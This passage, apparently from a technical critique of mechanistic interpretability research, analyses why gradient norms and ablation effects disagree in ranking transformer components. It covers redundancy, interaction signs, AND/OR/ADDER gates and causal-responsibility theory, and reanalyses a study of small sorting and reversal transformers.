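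Removing two of these three components lowers the margin to −0.5 and makes the answer wrong, although removing either one alone leaves it correct. The same happens in the OR example, but here no component compensates for another, because each contributes the same amount whether or not the others are present. So finding that gradients overrate components, and that removing them together does more damage than removing them separately, is not enough to establish that one component takes over from another. This matters for Ye's joint ablations, which also score whole answers as right or wrong.

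The size of the joint effect depends on the metric. For components 1 and 2:

| Damage measured as | Remove 1 | Remove 2 | Remove both | Joint minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in margin | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rise in loss | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The components have independent effects on the margin but not on the loss. The loss rises more steeply as the margin falls, so ablating any two helpful contributions to the same margin together increases the loss by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each alone. Counting wrong answers exaggerates this further because it misses any fall in the margin that leaves it above zero.

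*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that take both images and text. It examines cases where a picture conflicts with what the model learned in training, and identifies heads that promote the learned answer, including 21 in Qwen-VL 7B. Among the examples where ablating all 21 heads flipped the answer, ablating any single head was not enough to flip it in 85.5 percent. In PaliGemma 3B the share was 35.3 percent, and one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect. Even where the effect was spread over many heads, ablating one of them lowered the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7.

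The paper describes the examples that no single-head ablation could flip as "fully compensated". A large enough margin would also produce such examples, and the measurable drops in margin suggest that it explains at least some of them. A fairer test for compensation would compare the effect of ablating the whole group on the margin with the sum of the single-head effects.

### Pairwise interaction and its sign

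With $D(S)$ again standing for the damage from ablating the set $S$, the pairwise interaction between components $i$ and $j$ is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

$$I(i,j)=D(\{i,j\})-D(\{i\})-D(\{j\})$$

A positive value means that the joint ablation is superadditive, and a negative value that it is subadditive. The same quantity can be written as

$$I(i,j)=\bigl[D(\{i,j\})-D(\{i\})\bigr]-D(\{j\}),$$

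which is how much more damage the removal of $j$ does once $i$ is gone. In the OR example it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) applies this difference to the model's full set of output scores and extends it to interactions among larger sets. In its main example, GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, play a large part in writing the correct name to the output. Ablating all three changes the margin between the two names, which starts at 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Here a superadditive result goes with redundancy, as in the OR example.

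Other papers use "redundancy" for the opposite sign. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) ablated all 15 pairs among the six most important heads of a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments, and they read a negative interaction as redundancy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied heads in Gemma-2-9B-it involved in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They divided each pair's joint effect by the sum of its single effects, and called the pair redundant if the ratio was below 1 and synergistic if it was above 1.

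The logical AND, $f(a,b)=ab$, helps explain the disagreement. If a behaviour needs both components, removing either one lowers the output by 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The second removal is redundant because the first has already eliminated the behaviour. Only in an OR structure is a component itself redundant, because the model can do without it as long as the other is present.

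A subadditive result can also occur because the measured damage has a maximum. In the additive example, removing components 1 and 2 makes the model's answer wrong, and so does removing component 4. Removing all three still produces only one wrong answer, so the groups {1, 2} and {4} have an interaction of −1 in wrong answers, even though their contributions add. The same additive model therefore produces both positive and negative interactions, depending on which components the experimenter removes.

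The published pair tables raise further doubts. Rai and Ganguly's most negative interaction is −1.51, for two heads in the first layer. Removing them separately caused 2.24 units of damage in total, while removing them together caused 0.73. But their table implies that removing the stronger head alone caused about 1.51 units, so also removing the weaker one would have undone half of that damage. For all four same-layer pairs in the table, the joint damage equals the damage from removing the weaker head alone, to within rounding. This would happen if the code switched off only one head per layer. The four results are therefore weak evidence of redundancy, though they make the sign convention clear.

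Jain and colleagues' ratios are as follows. KL divergence measures how far the ablation moves the model's probabilities for the next token.

| Pair of heads (layer and head) | Joint KL divergence | Sum of single values | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.740 | synergistic |
| L26H6 and L22H9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.507 | synergistic |
| L26H6 and L22H3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.426 | synergistic |
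| L22H9 and L18H5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.277 | strongly redundant |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.235 | strongly redundant |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.161 | strongly redundant |

The paper describes the heads in the last three pairs as backups that can replace one another. But in each pair, the effect of removing both heads is less than half the sum of their individual effects, so it is also smaller than the effect of removing the more important head alone. If the heads could replace each other, removing both would do at least as much damage as removing either one. The smaller joint effect suggests instead that the heads push the output in opposite directions, so the effects of removing them largely cancel.

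The metric could produce such ratios without any interaction. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the output scores. If ablating one head changes the scores by a vector $u$, ablating another changes them by $v$, and the changes simply add, the ratio is about

$$\frac{\lVert u+v\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

with lengths that weight each score by how much it affects the probabilities. This equals 2 when the two changes are identical, 1 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. All six ratios fall between 0 and 2, so purely additive heads could have produced every one of them.

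*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) overstates the case when it calls non-additive ablation effects "the signature of redundancy", because both superadditive and subadditive effects have several possible explanations. A superadditive effect could come from an OR structure, spare margin or a curved loss, and a subadditive effect could come from an AND structure, a ceiling on damage or two effects that cancel. Measuring the interaction on the margin, where possible, rules out some of these alternatives.

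### AND, OR and ADDER gates in circuits

The sign of an interaction also depends on whether the activation patching experiment uses noising or denoising. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces some activations with their values from the corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores some activations to their clean values.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort the connections in a circuit. They distinguish three kinds of gate, according to how a component combines the signals it receives. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. In their toy model, two attention heads output constants, and a function of their sum $x$ produces the result:

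$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AND:}&\quad \text{ReLU}(x-1)\\
\text{OR:}&\quad 1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)\\
\text{ADDER:}&\quad \text{ReLU}(x)
\end{aligned}$$

Both heads output 1 in the AND and OR gates. In the ADDER gate, they output 1 and 1.5. Corruption sets a head's output to zero. The effects of breaking and restoring heads A and B are then:

| Gate | Break A, B, both | Interaction when breaking | Restore A, B, both | Interaction when restoring |
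|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 0 |

Breaking one head at a time (noising) identifies both inputs of the AND and ADDER gates but neither input of the OR gate. Restoring one head at a time instead misses both inputs of the AND gate and identifies those of the other two. Chen and colleagues prove this result in general. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss OR gates.

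Search methods differ in how much of an OR gate they miss. Edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to the connections between components, scores each connection with all the others intact. Under noising it finds neither input of an OR gate, because the OR function is flat when both inputs are on. A greedy search tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal does little harm. It removes the first input it tests, because the output doesn't change, but keeps the second, because removing both makes the output collapse. A third type of method trains a mask over all the connections at once. It also keeps one input, and which one depends on the mask's starting values.

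Chen and colleagues run both procedures to tell the gates apart. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, as part of an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and as part of an ADDER gate if both do. The classification works only if the two searches are equally strict. If one keeps far more connections than the other, some ADDER connections appear in only one circuit and are misclassified as AND or OR connections. The researchers therefore compared circuits with equal numbers of connections, which assumes that circuits of equal size come from equally strict searches.

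The classification was tested in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, by removing one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results fit the definitions, although the single removals partly repeat the test that produced the classification. The comparison between one and two removals is stronger evidence because the classification didn't use it.

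Chen and colleagues also measured completeness, meaning how badly the model performs after they remove the whole circuit. They tested circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections on three tasks. Removing circuits found by combining noising and denoising hurt performance more than removing equally large circuits found by noising alone. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching, as the toy model predicts.

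The combined circuits also varied less between runs than the noising circuits. The researchers produced 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of them. With 5,000 connections on the Mary and John task, two noising circuits from the mask-training method differed by about 510 more connections than two combined circuits. With edge attribution patching, they differed by only about 15 more. The greater variation among noising circuits is consistent with a search that keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate. It also means that two researchers could publish different circuits for the same behaviour without either making a mistake.

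When run in isolation, however, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate. An OR gate needs only one working input, so a circuit can perform well without the redundant input.

The recovered gates are consistent with what the heads do. Inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads (heads that look for earlier occurrences of a pattern and copy what followed) feeding into one later head. Inputs to AND gates usually came from heads with different functions. But the number of each kind of gate depended on the search method. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections, so the proportions don't reliably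 show how much redundancy the model contains.

Noising and denoising can both miss some kinds of redundancy if the metric counts only right and wrong answers. In the additive example, the answer is correct only if component 4 and at least two of the other three are on. Breaking one of those three in the intact model doesn't change the answer, and neither does restoring one after removing all four. Chen and colleagues used KL divergence, which would detect smaller changes. The same four components form an ADDER gate when the effect is measured by the margin.

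### How theories of causation credit redundant causes

Philosophers encountered this problem long before transformers existed. Redundant causes are one reason to doubt the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, which holds that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of discussion have cast doubt on any analysis that simple.

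A standard illustration is a firing squad of two soldiers whose shots would each be fatal. As with the two rocks that hit the bottle together, testing the soldiers one at a time suggests that neither caused the death. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) use this example, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to explain why gradients can vanish when several positions in an attention head carry the same information. They argue that the joint effect is the relevant measure if an intervention would change several interacting parts at once, and that otherwise the individual effect is.

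Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to give redundant causes partial credit. They build on an account in which $A$ can be a cause of an outcome even if the outcome doesn't depend on $A$ as things stand, provided that it would depend on $A$ under some change to the other circumstances. These changes must not prevent the outcome as long as $A$ stays in place. The degree of responsibility is then

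$$\text{dr}(A)=\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on $A$. If $A$ is not a cause under any permitted change, the degree is zero.

When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so $k=0$ and each has a responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. These values measure how close each voter is to being decisive. They are not shares of the outcome, since the eleven of them add up to more than 1.

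In the firing squad, each soldier becomes decisive once the other holds fire, so each has a responsibility of ½. So do the two components in the OR example. In an AND structure, both have a responsibility of 1. In the additive example, component 4 has a responsibility of 1, while each of the others has ½ because removing one other component makes it decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a similar case with weighted votes. One voter's large block is decisive, so that voter has a responsibility of 1. Another voter has ½ because they would become decisive if the first split the block evenly.

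Backup is harder to handle because the answer depends on which changes we allow. In the preemption version of the bottle example, where Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if we allow a situation in which Billy throws but his rock doesn't hit. Chockler and Halpern note that allowing this may be unreasonable, since the story says his aim is perfect. If we don't allow it, we have to imagine that Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's responsibility drops to ½.

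In a neural network, an experimenter can create the disputed situation directly. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers while holding the heads their method had identified as backups at their intact-model outputs, so the backups couldn't respond to the removal. The margin for the correct name fell sharply. Whether the name movers get full or partial credit therefore depends on whether holding a backup fixed is a fair test, which the formula doesn't determine.

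Andreas and Günther (2022) propose a different theory, which counts redundant causes as causes without removing any of them. They start with a model that leaves open which events occur, add the candidate cause, and check whether the outcome follows. In an OR structure, each cause is enough to produce the outcome, so each counts in full. Denoising is similar, but it sets the other components to corrupted values instead of leaving them open.

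Researchers usually average importance over many prompts, which can make redundancy even harder to identify. Chockler and Halpern describe a different firing squad, in which only one of ten marksmen has a live bullet. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If nobody knows who has the live bullet and all ten are equally likely to have it, each has an expected responsibility of 1/10, which they call the degree of blame. An average over prompts has the same form. A head with a low average may be redundant on every prompt, or it may be decisive on a tenth of them and irrelevant on the rest. Only the results for individual prompts can distinguish these cases.

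The degree of responsibility also does not measure how large an effect is, and finding $k$ takes many experiments. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing the degree of responsibility is, in general, at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

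## The sorting and reversal experiments

Ye blames the mismatch between gradient and ablation rankings on both depth and redundancy. On this account, early heads receive large gradients because of their position in the network, and removing one has little effect because others do the same job. The models are small enough to ablate every component, and the published tables are detailed enough to test much of the argument.

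### Models, tasks and labels

Ye trained four-layer transformers to either reverse or sort a sequence of integers between 1 and 99. Each layer has four attention heads and one MLP, and the residual stream has 128 dimensions. Training sequences contained 3 to 7 integers, and training ran for at most 15,000 steps with a target accuracy of 90 percent. Ye trained ten models per task from different random seeds but dropped one reversal model that never reached a usable accuracy on longer sequences, leaving nine reversal models and ten sorting models.

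All the measurements use sequences of 8 to 11 integers, longer than any in training. For each model, Ye chose a length at which it got between 20 and 75 percent of the sequences entirely right. Below 20 percent, the model hasn't learned to handle the new length, and above 75 percent, according to Ye, the effects of removing a component are too small to measure reliably. The experiments therefore test how the models generalise to longer inputs, and a component that is important here could be unimportant on sequences of five integers.

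Every component gets a weight-gradient norm $G_i$ and an ablation score $C_i$, which is the fall in exact-match accuracy after mean ablation. Zero ablation serves as a check. With ranks running from 1 for the smallest score to 20 for the largest, the gap between the two is

$$\Delta_i=\text{rank}(G_i)-\text{rank}(C_i).$$

Ye calls a component with a gap of 6 or more a Gradient Bloat, one with a gap of −6 or less a Hidden Hero, and anything in between aligned. For example, a head that ranks 18th by gradient and 5th by ablation has a gap of 13, so it is a Gradient Bloat.

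Even if the two rankings were unrelated, many components would get each label. Of the 400 possible pairs of ranks, 105 have a gap of 6 or more, and another 105 have a gap of −6 or less. By chance alone, about 26 percent of components would be Bloats and 26 percent Heroes, or 4.2 of each among a model's 16 heads. The sorting models averaged 3.5 Bloats and 3.1 Heroes among their heads. Ye doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from the definitions and the published counts. The labels are informative only if they fall in a pattern that chance wouldn't produce, or if they predict something Ye didn't use to assign them.

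### How well the rankings agreed

With mean ablation, the rank correlation averaged 0.72 on reversal, with individual models ranging from 0.59 to 0.82, and 0.27 on sorting, with individual models ranging from −0.18 to 0.64. With zero ablation, the averages were 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain the difference between the tasks.

The sorting results don't support the claim in Ye's title that redundancy "inverts" attribution. An inverted ranking would have a negative correlation, and only one of the ten sorting models has one, small enough to be chance. The average correlation of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.08, so gradient norms did carry some information about which components mattered for sorting. The differences between models may mean little, because the correlations' standard deviation of 0.24 is about what chance gives for unrelated rankings of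 this length.

A check with activation patching, run on a single model that Ye describes as the best-characterised one, gave a correlation of −0.445 with the gradient ranking. Two unrelated rankings of 20 items would have a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in 20. Ye presents the check as preliminary confirmation, but doesn't describe the contrasting inputs and later lists activation patching among the questions for future work. The result is little more than a reason to run the experiment on all the models.

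### What depth alone predicts

The strongest pattern in the results is how the labels are distributed across layers, which Ye numbers from 0. In the sorting models, layer 1 contains 21 of the 35 Bloat heads, and layer 3 contains 17 of the 31 Hero heads. Ye interprets this as a division of labour in which early layers learn broad features and late layers carry out essential steps.

The paper also gives a simpler reason, which is that a component's position affects its gradient independently of its causal importance. The average gradient norms of the heads' value matrices were 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 from layer 0 to layer 3. Ye calls this a monotonic decrease, although layer 1 is higher than layer 0. We'd expect an overall fall like this in a Pre-LN model whatever the heads do.

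This alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that gradient rank depends only on the layer, in the order of those four norms, and that ablation rank is independent of the layer. The five components of layer 1 then take gradient ranks 16 to 20. A head with rank 18 is a Bloat if its ablation rank is 12 or lower, which happens 60 percent of the time. The average over the five ranks is also 60 percent, so the expected count is 24 Bloats among the 40 layer-1 heads in ten models. The expected values in the table come from this calculation, and the counts are Ye's.

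| Layer | Bloats counted | Bloats expected from depth | Heroes counted | Heroes expected from depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 21 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 24 |

The predicted counts are close to Ye's for Bloats and less close for Heroes, but they rank the layers in nearly the same order. Ye points out that the pattern holds at other thresholds, and the prediction does too. At thresholds of 4, 6 and 8, it gives 28, 24 and 20 Bloats in layer 1, where Ye counted 24, 21 and 18. The number of Heroes in layer 3 isn't evidence that late layers hold more than their share of the important heads, because layer 3 would have even more Heroes if the important heads were scattered at random over the layers. Depth doesn't, however, explain why particular late heads matter.

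In the reversal models, gradient norms also fall with depth, yet the gradient ranking agrees well with ablation. Ye attributes this to reversal spreading a simple mapping evenly across the layers, while sorting needs comparisons that happen late. But an even spread would make the agreement worse. If gradients ranked components strictly by layer and every layer had the same average ablation rank, the correlation could not exceed about 0.24, even with a perfect order inside each layer. The reversal models' correlation of 0.72 suggests that early components also mattered more for reversal. Perhaps gradient norms rank components mostly by depth on both tasks, and depth is a good guide to importance only for reversal.

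Depth was a good guide to layer importance in a much larger model. In *CascadeFormer*, Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026) trained a 16-layer Pre-LN language model with about 1.2 billion parameters and summed each layer's weight-gradient norms over the whole of training. They then bypassed each layer in turn and measured the rise in perplexity. The layer rankings by gradient norm and by rise in perplexity had a correlation of 0.62. As with reversal, this agreement may only mean that gradients and importance both fell with depth. It doesn't show whether gradient norms can identify the important heads within a layer.

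In a further experiment, Ahmad and colleagues rescaled the gradients during training to give every layer the same norm. The deep layers then contributed less than before. But when they ran each of the last four layers of an eight-layer model several times with shared weights, which gives the gradient more paths back to those layers, the layers became more important. So a large gradient can accompany a layer's importance without causing it. Normalising scores within each layer would discard useful information in a model like theirs.

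### Removing Heroes and Bloats in pairs

To test the labels, Ye removed the two most extreme components of each class in every model. These are the average losses of accuracy, in percentage points, with standard deviations:

| Task | Two Heroes removed | Two Bloats removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 36.4 ± 22.8 | 10.1 ± 10.4 |
| Sorting | 13.9 ± 9.4 | 25.4 ± 23.2 |

The abstract reports the 36.4-point loss right after describing the failure on sorting, but the figure comes from reversal, where gradient norms rank components well. The result is still useful because it shows that even with a correlation of 0.72, a few components with small gradients can matter a great deal, and pruning by gradient norm could remove them. However, some of the loss is built into the test, because Ye used the single-ablation effects to decide which components were Heroes.

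On sorting, by contrast, removing two Bloats did more damage than removing two Heroes. The 11.5-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it may not be real, but the results don't support the abstract's description of Bloats as having negligible functional impact. If anything, the low-gradient Heroes were the better pair of heads to remove. The gradient ranking looked wrong because Ye compared it with single ablations, and it agrees better with the damage from removing two components together.

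### The 14-fold ratio

Ye resolves this apparent paradox by arguing that the Bloats form a redundant circuit. The evidence is a comparison between removing each Bloat alone and removing them all jointly, in the ten sorting models:

| Seed | Rank correlation | Accuracy before ablation (%) | Average drop, one Bloat removed | Drop, Bloats removed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.55 | 78 | 9.0 | 14 |
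| 123 | 0.64 | 78 | 4.0 | 52 |
| 456 | 0.00 | 65 | 9.5 | 41 |
| 789 | 0.21 | 64 | 1.3 | 36 |
| 1010 | 0.26 | 66 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 2020 | −0.18 | 67 | 3.6 | 53 |
| 3030 | 0.41 | 72 | −1.3 | 10 |
| 4040 | 0.15 | 73 | −0.5 | 73 |
| 5050 | 0.49 | 72 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 6060 | 0.20 | 72 | 2.7 | 72 |

Ye reports that removing one Bloat lowers performance by 3.1 points on average. Removing them together lowers it by 43.8 points, about 14 times as much, and Ye describes this joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict.

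The effect of a joint ablation should be compared with the sum of the single-head effects, not their average. If three heads contribute independently and removing each one lowers the score by 3 points, removing all three should lower it by 9. Dividing 9 by the average would give a ratio of 3 and wrongly suggest redundancy. The correct comparison requires the number of heads in each joint ablation, which the paper doesn't report.

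The counts by layer allow a rough estimate of the corrected ratio. Ten models had 35 Bloat heads in total, or 3.5 each on average, so the single effects would add up to about 3.5 × 3.1 = 10.9 points. The joint damage is about 4 times that. The ratio would be about 7 if the joint test removed only two components per model, as the pruning test did, and below 4 if it also included MLPs labelled as Bloats, which the count of 35 leaves out. The paper does not report any of these corrected ratios.

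The decimals in the table suggest that the joint test often removed more than two components. All the baselines and joint drops are whole percentages. If the accuracies after single ablations were too, an average over two components would end in .0 or .5. The averages for seeds 789, 2020, 3030 and 6060 don't, so each must include at least three Bloats. This would also explain why the joint drops average 43.8 points here and only 25.4 in the pruning test.

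In seed 42, the joint ablation was subadditive. Ablating the Bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and ablating them together lowered it by 14. These figures would be equal if there were only one Bloat, so there must be at least two, and their individual drops must add up to at least 18 points. In the other nine models, the joint drop is larger than the sum of the individual drops for any number of Bloats up to four, usually by a wide margin. Accuracy fell to zero in seeds 4040 and 6060, so the test may understate the damage there. Most of the sorting models therefore show a superadditive effect on accuracy, but it is several times smaller than a factor of 14.

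If redundancy caused the poor agreement between the rankings, joint ablation should do the most damage to the models with the worst agreement. It tended to do so across the ten models, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between the second and last columns of the table, although with so few models this could be chance. The correlation could also arise without redundancy, because a model whose rankings disagree more has more Bloats by definition, so the joint test removes more of its heads and does more damage.

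### Is it redundancy?

A superadditive drop in accuracy can have several causes, and Ye offers a hypothesis about how redundant circuits form. Some facts about the models count against the simplest version of this hypothesis, in which the Bloats take over from one another.

Most of the Bloats are in the same layer. Heads in one layer read the same residual stream in parallel, so none can change its output in response to the removal of another. Ye's statement that individual Bloats "compensate for one another" therefore cannot be true of two heads in layer 1. Both heads might supply the same information all along, or later components might respond when heads are removed. The joint ablation doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

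Redundancy also does not by itself give a component a large gradient, since both gradients are zero in the OR example. The Bloats, with their large gradients and small individual effects, look more like the additive example, where the margin is large enough that removing any one component doesn't change the number of right answers.

How much superadditivity the metric could produce in these models depends on how the margins vary from one sequence to the next. A sequence's margin here is the margin of its weakest token, so the model gets the whole sequence right if this is positive. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with 70 percent of sequences above zero, close to the average baseline, and each removal lowers all of them by the same amount. If removing one head lowers accuracy by 3.1 points, removing 3.5 heads lowers it by about 11, hardly more than the sum. Independent heads could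 produce a drop of 43.8 points only if few sequences had margins just above zero and many had slightly larger ones. This distribution is possible, but the metric doesn't explain the result without it. Plotting the margins would settle the question.

The two scores also depend on different sequences. Accuracy can fall only on sequences that the intact model gets right. The loss gradient is largest where the model does badly, because the derivative with respect to the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.05 when $p = 0.95$ and 0.9 when $p = 0.1$. Ye's sorting models got between 22 and 36 percent of the test sequences wrong. A head could be redundant on the sequences they got right and still receive a large gradient from the others, in which case both scores would be accurate, but for different inputs.

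Heads can also share a task by dividing it. Urdshals and Nasufi (2024), in *Structure Development in List Sorting Transformers*, studied a sorting transformer without MLPs and found that its heads came to split the vocabulary between them. This doesn't fit the Bloats well. If a head handled a quarter of the integers, about 90 percent of random lists of eight would contain at least one of them, so removing that head alone should ruin most of the answers, unless another head could cover the missing range. Removing a single head from the Bloats has only a small effect, which suggests overlap or spare margin instead.

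Removing several heads at once could also do damage unrelated to their functions. When three of a layer's four heads are set to their average outputs, the later layers receive a residual stream unlike any in training. Ye does not report ablating the same number of other heads together in the same layer, so there is no measure of how much harm this does on its own.

### Noise in the ablation ranking

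Ye doesn't say how many sequences each measurement used, but the accuracies are whole-number percentages, as they would be with 100 sequences. With that many, an accuracy of 70 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The error in a drop is smaller if both runs use the same sequences, but drops of one to three points would still be hard to rank, and many of the 20 components may have effects of about that size. Two of the ten average drops for single Bloats are negative, meaning accuracy rose slightly after removal.

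Noise in the ablation ranking lowers its correlation with every other score, even a perfect one. If single ablations have larger effects on reversal, the ranking there would be more reliable, which might explain some of the difference between the tasks. Noise also creates Bloats and Heroes, because underestimating a component's effect moves it towards Bloat and overestimating it moves it towards Hero. When Ye removes several Bloats together, some of the extra damage may therefore come from heads whose single effects were underestimated.

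Small samples could also explain why two of the baselines in the table, for seeds 42 and 123, are 78 percent when the stated upper limit is 75. If Ye chose the test length on one sample and measured the baseline on another, a difference of three points would not be surprising. The two models may equally exceed the limit for some other reason. They also have the highest rank correlations of the ten.

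### Recurring head numbers

Ye reports that some heads keep the same role across seeds. Head 3 in layer 3 is a Hero in 7 of the 10 sorting models, and heads 1 and 3 in layer 1 are each a Bloat in 6. Ye argues that this consistency suggests real functional roles.

However, the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Heads in the same layer have the same architecture and start from random weights drawn in the same way, so head 3 is no more likely than head 2 to take on a particular job. The recurrences are also no more frequent than we'd expect by chance. In layer 3, 17 of the 40 heads are Heroes, or 42.5 percent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the four heads is a Hero in 7 or more of the 10 models is about 27 percent. In layer 1, the average head is a Bloat in 5.25 models, so two heads with 6 are close to the average. These figures, too, are calculated from Ye's counts and don't appear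 in the paper.

To find out whether a role recurs, researchers have to match heads by what they do. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared heads' attention patterns across separately trained models, pairing each head with the most similar one in the same layer of the other model. They trained 50 models for each of their smaller designs. In an eight-layer design, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, and heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match. In deeper layers, heads without a close match tended to be more important than others in the same layer. A Hero may therefore have no clear counterpart in another model, even if both models sort equally well.

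Ye has the material for such a comparison. The paper shows attention patterns from the model with seed 2020. Heads 0 and 1 of layer 3, the examples of Heroes, attend to particular positions, while the Bloats from layer 1 have diffuse patterns or put their attention on a single token. If the same contrast appeared in the other nine models, even in differently numbered heads, it would be better evidence for roles than the counts are.

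### Controls that would separate the explanations

Depth is the easiest explanation to rule out, because comparing gradient and ablation ranks only among heads in the same layer removes differences between layers from both. Four heads are too few for a meaningful correlation in one model, but the ten sorting models provide 40 such within-layer comparisons. If agreement within layers is also poor, gradient norms fail for reasons other than depth. For the joint ablations, a fair control would remove an equal number of non-Bloat heads from the same layer. This is possible in many of the models, since layer 1 has on average 2.1 Bloats and 1.9 other heads per model.

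Corrections for depth matter beyond toy tasks. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that, in the models it examined, the gradient-based score a feature needed to rank in the top 2 percent of its layer fell 20-fold from layer 1 to layer 23. A single cut-off for all layers would select far too many features from early layers and too few from late ones.

A score can also use the direction of the gradient and ignore its size. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*, 2026) take gradients with respect to each head's value and output weights, the same weights Ye uses. They average these gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, collect the averages from many prompts, and find the main directions of each layer's gradients. A head's score is its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way. Doubling all the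 gradients in a layer changes neither factor. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, they report that earlier work had already identified all ten of the top-scoring heads. Weight gradients can evidently be informative about heads, even if their norms alone are a poor guide on the sorting task.

To support conclusions about "first-order gradient attribution" in general, Ye would also need to test other first-order scores. Ye concedes that gradient magnitude measures sensitivity to changes in the weights and not a component's contribution to the output, but doesn't compare it with weight times gradient or output times gradient. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) proposes one such score, which combines weights with gradients to find the parameters that most affect a language model's behaviour. If output times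 gradient ranked the sorting components well, the problem would be the use of gradient magnitude. If it also failed, curvature and the choice of metric would be the next explanations to test.

To separate redundancy from the effects of the metric, the experiment should measure loss or margin as well as exact matches, on sequences that the intact model gets right, and compute gradients on the same sequences. It could then remove heads one at a time. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) does something similar in a language model whose MLP blocks consist of many small networks called experts, only a few of which are active for each token. It removes between one and seven of the active experts in a layer and records the rise in loss. In layer 15, the average rise grew from 0.082 with one expert removed to 0.431 with seven. But the median with seven removed stayed below 0.02, so a minority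 of tokens accounted for most of the rise. The average alone would not have shown this unevenness, and the 43.8-point drop in Ye's models could be similarly uneven.

If the effects on the margin of removing each Bloat alone added up to the effect of removing them together, spare margin would be enough to explain the collapse in accuracy. If the joint effect were larger than that sum, the next test would be to remove one Bloat while holding all later components at their outputs from the intact model. A larger loss than in the ordinary single ablation would mean that later layers normally compensate for some of the damage. If the loss stayed the same, it would be more likely that the Bloats supply overlapping information.

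## Redundant attention positions and vanishing gradients

Ye's Bloats have large gradients but small ablation effects, and redundancy alone explains only the small effects. Inside an attention head, redundancy between token positions can shrink a gradient almost to zero. When two positions carry similar information and one loses attention, softmax moves the lost weight to the other, and the head's output barely changes. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *GIM*.

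Below, $a_j$ is the attention score that goes into the softmax for position $j$, and $s_j$ is the attention weight that comes out.

### Why the gradient vanishes

Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights [0.5, 0.5, 0], and the values there are [1, 1, 0]. Its output is 1. If either of the first two scores drops far enough on its own, its weight moves to the other position and the output is still 1. If both drop far below the third, the weights become [0, 0, 1] and the output falls to 0, so the two scores act as the inputs to an OR gate.

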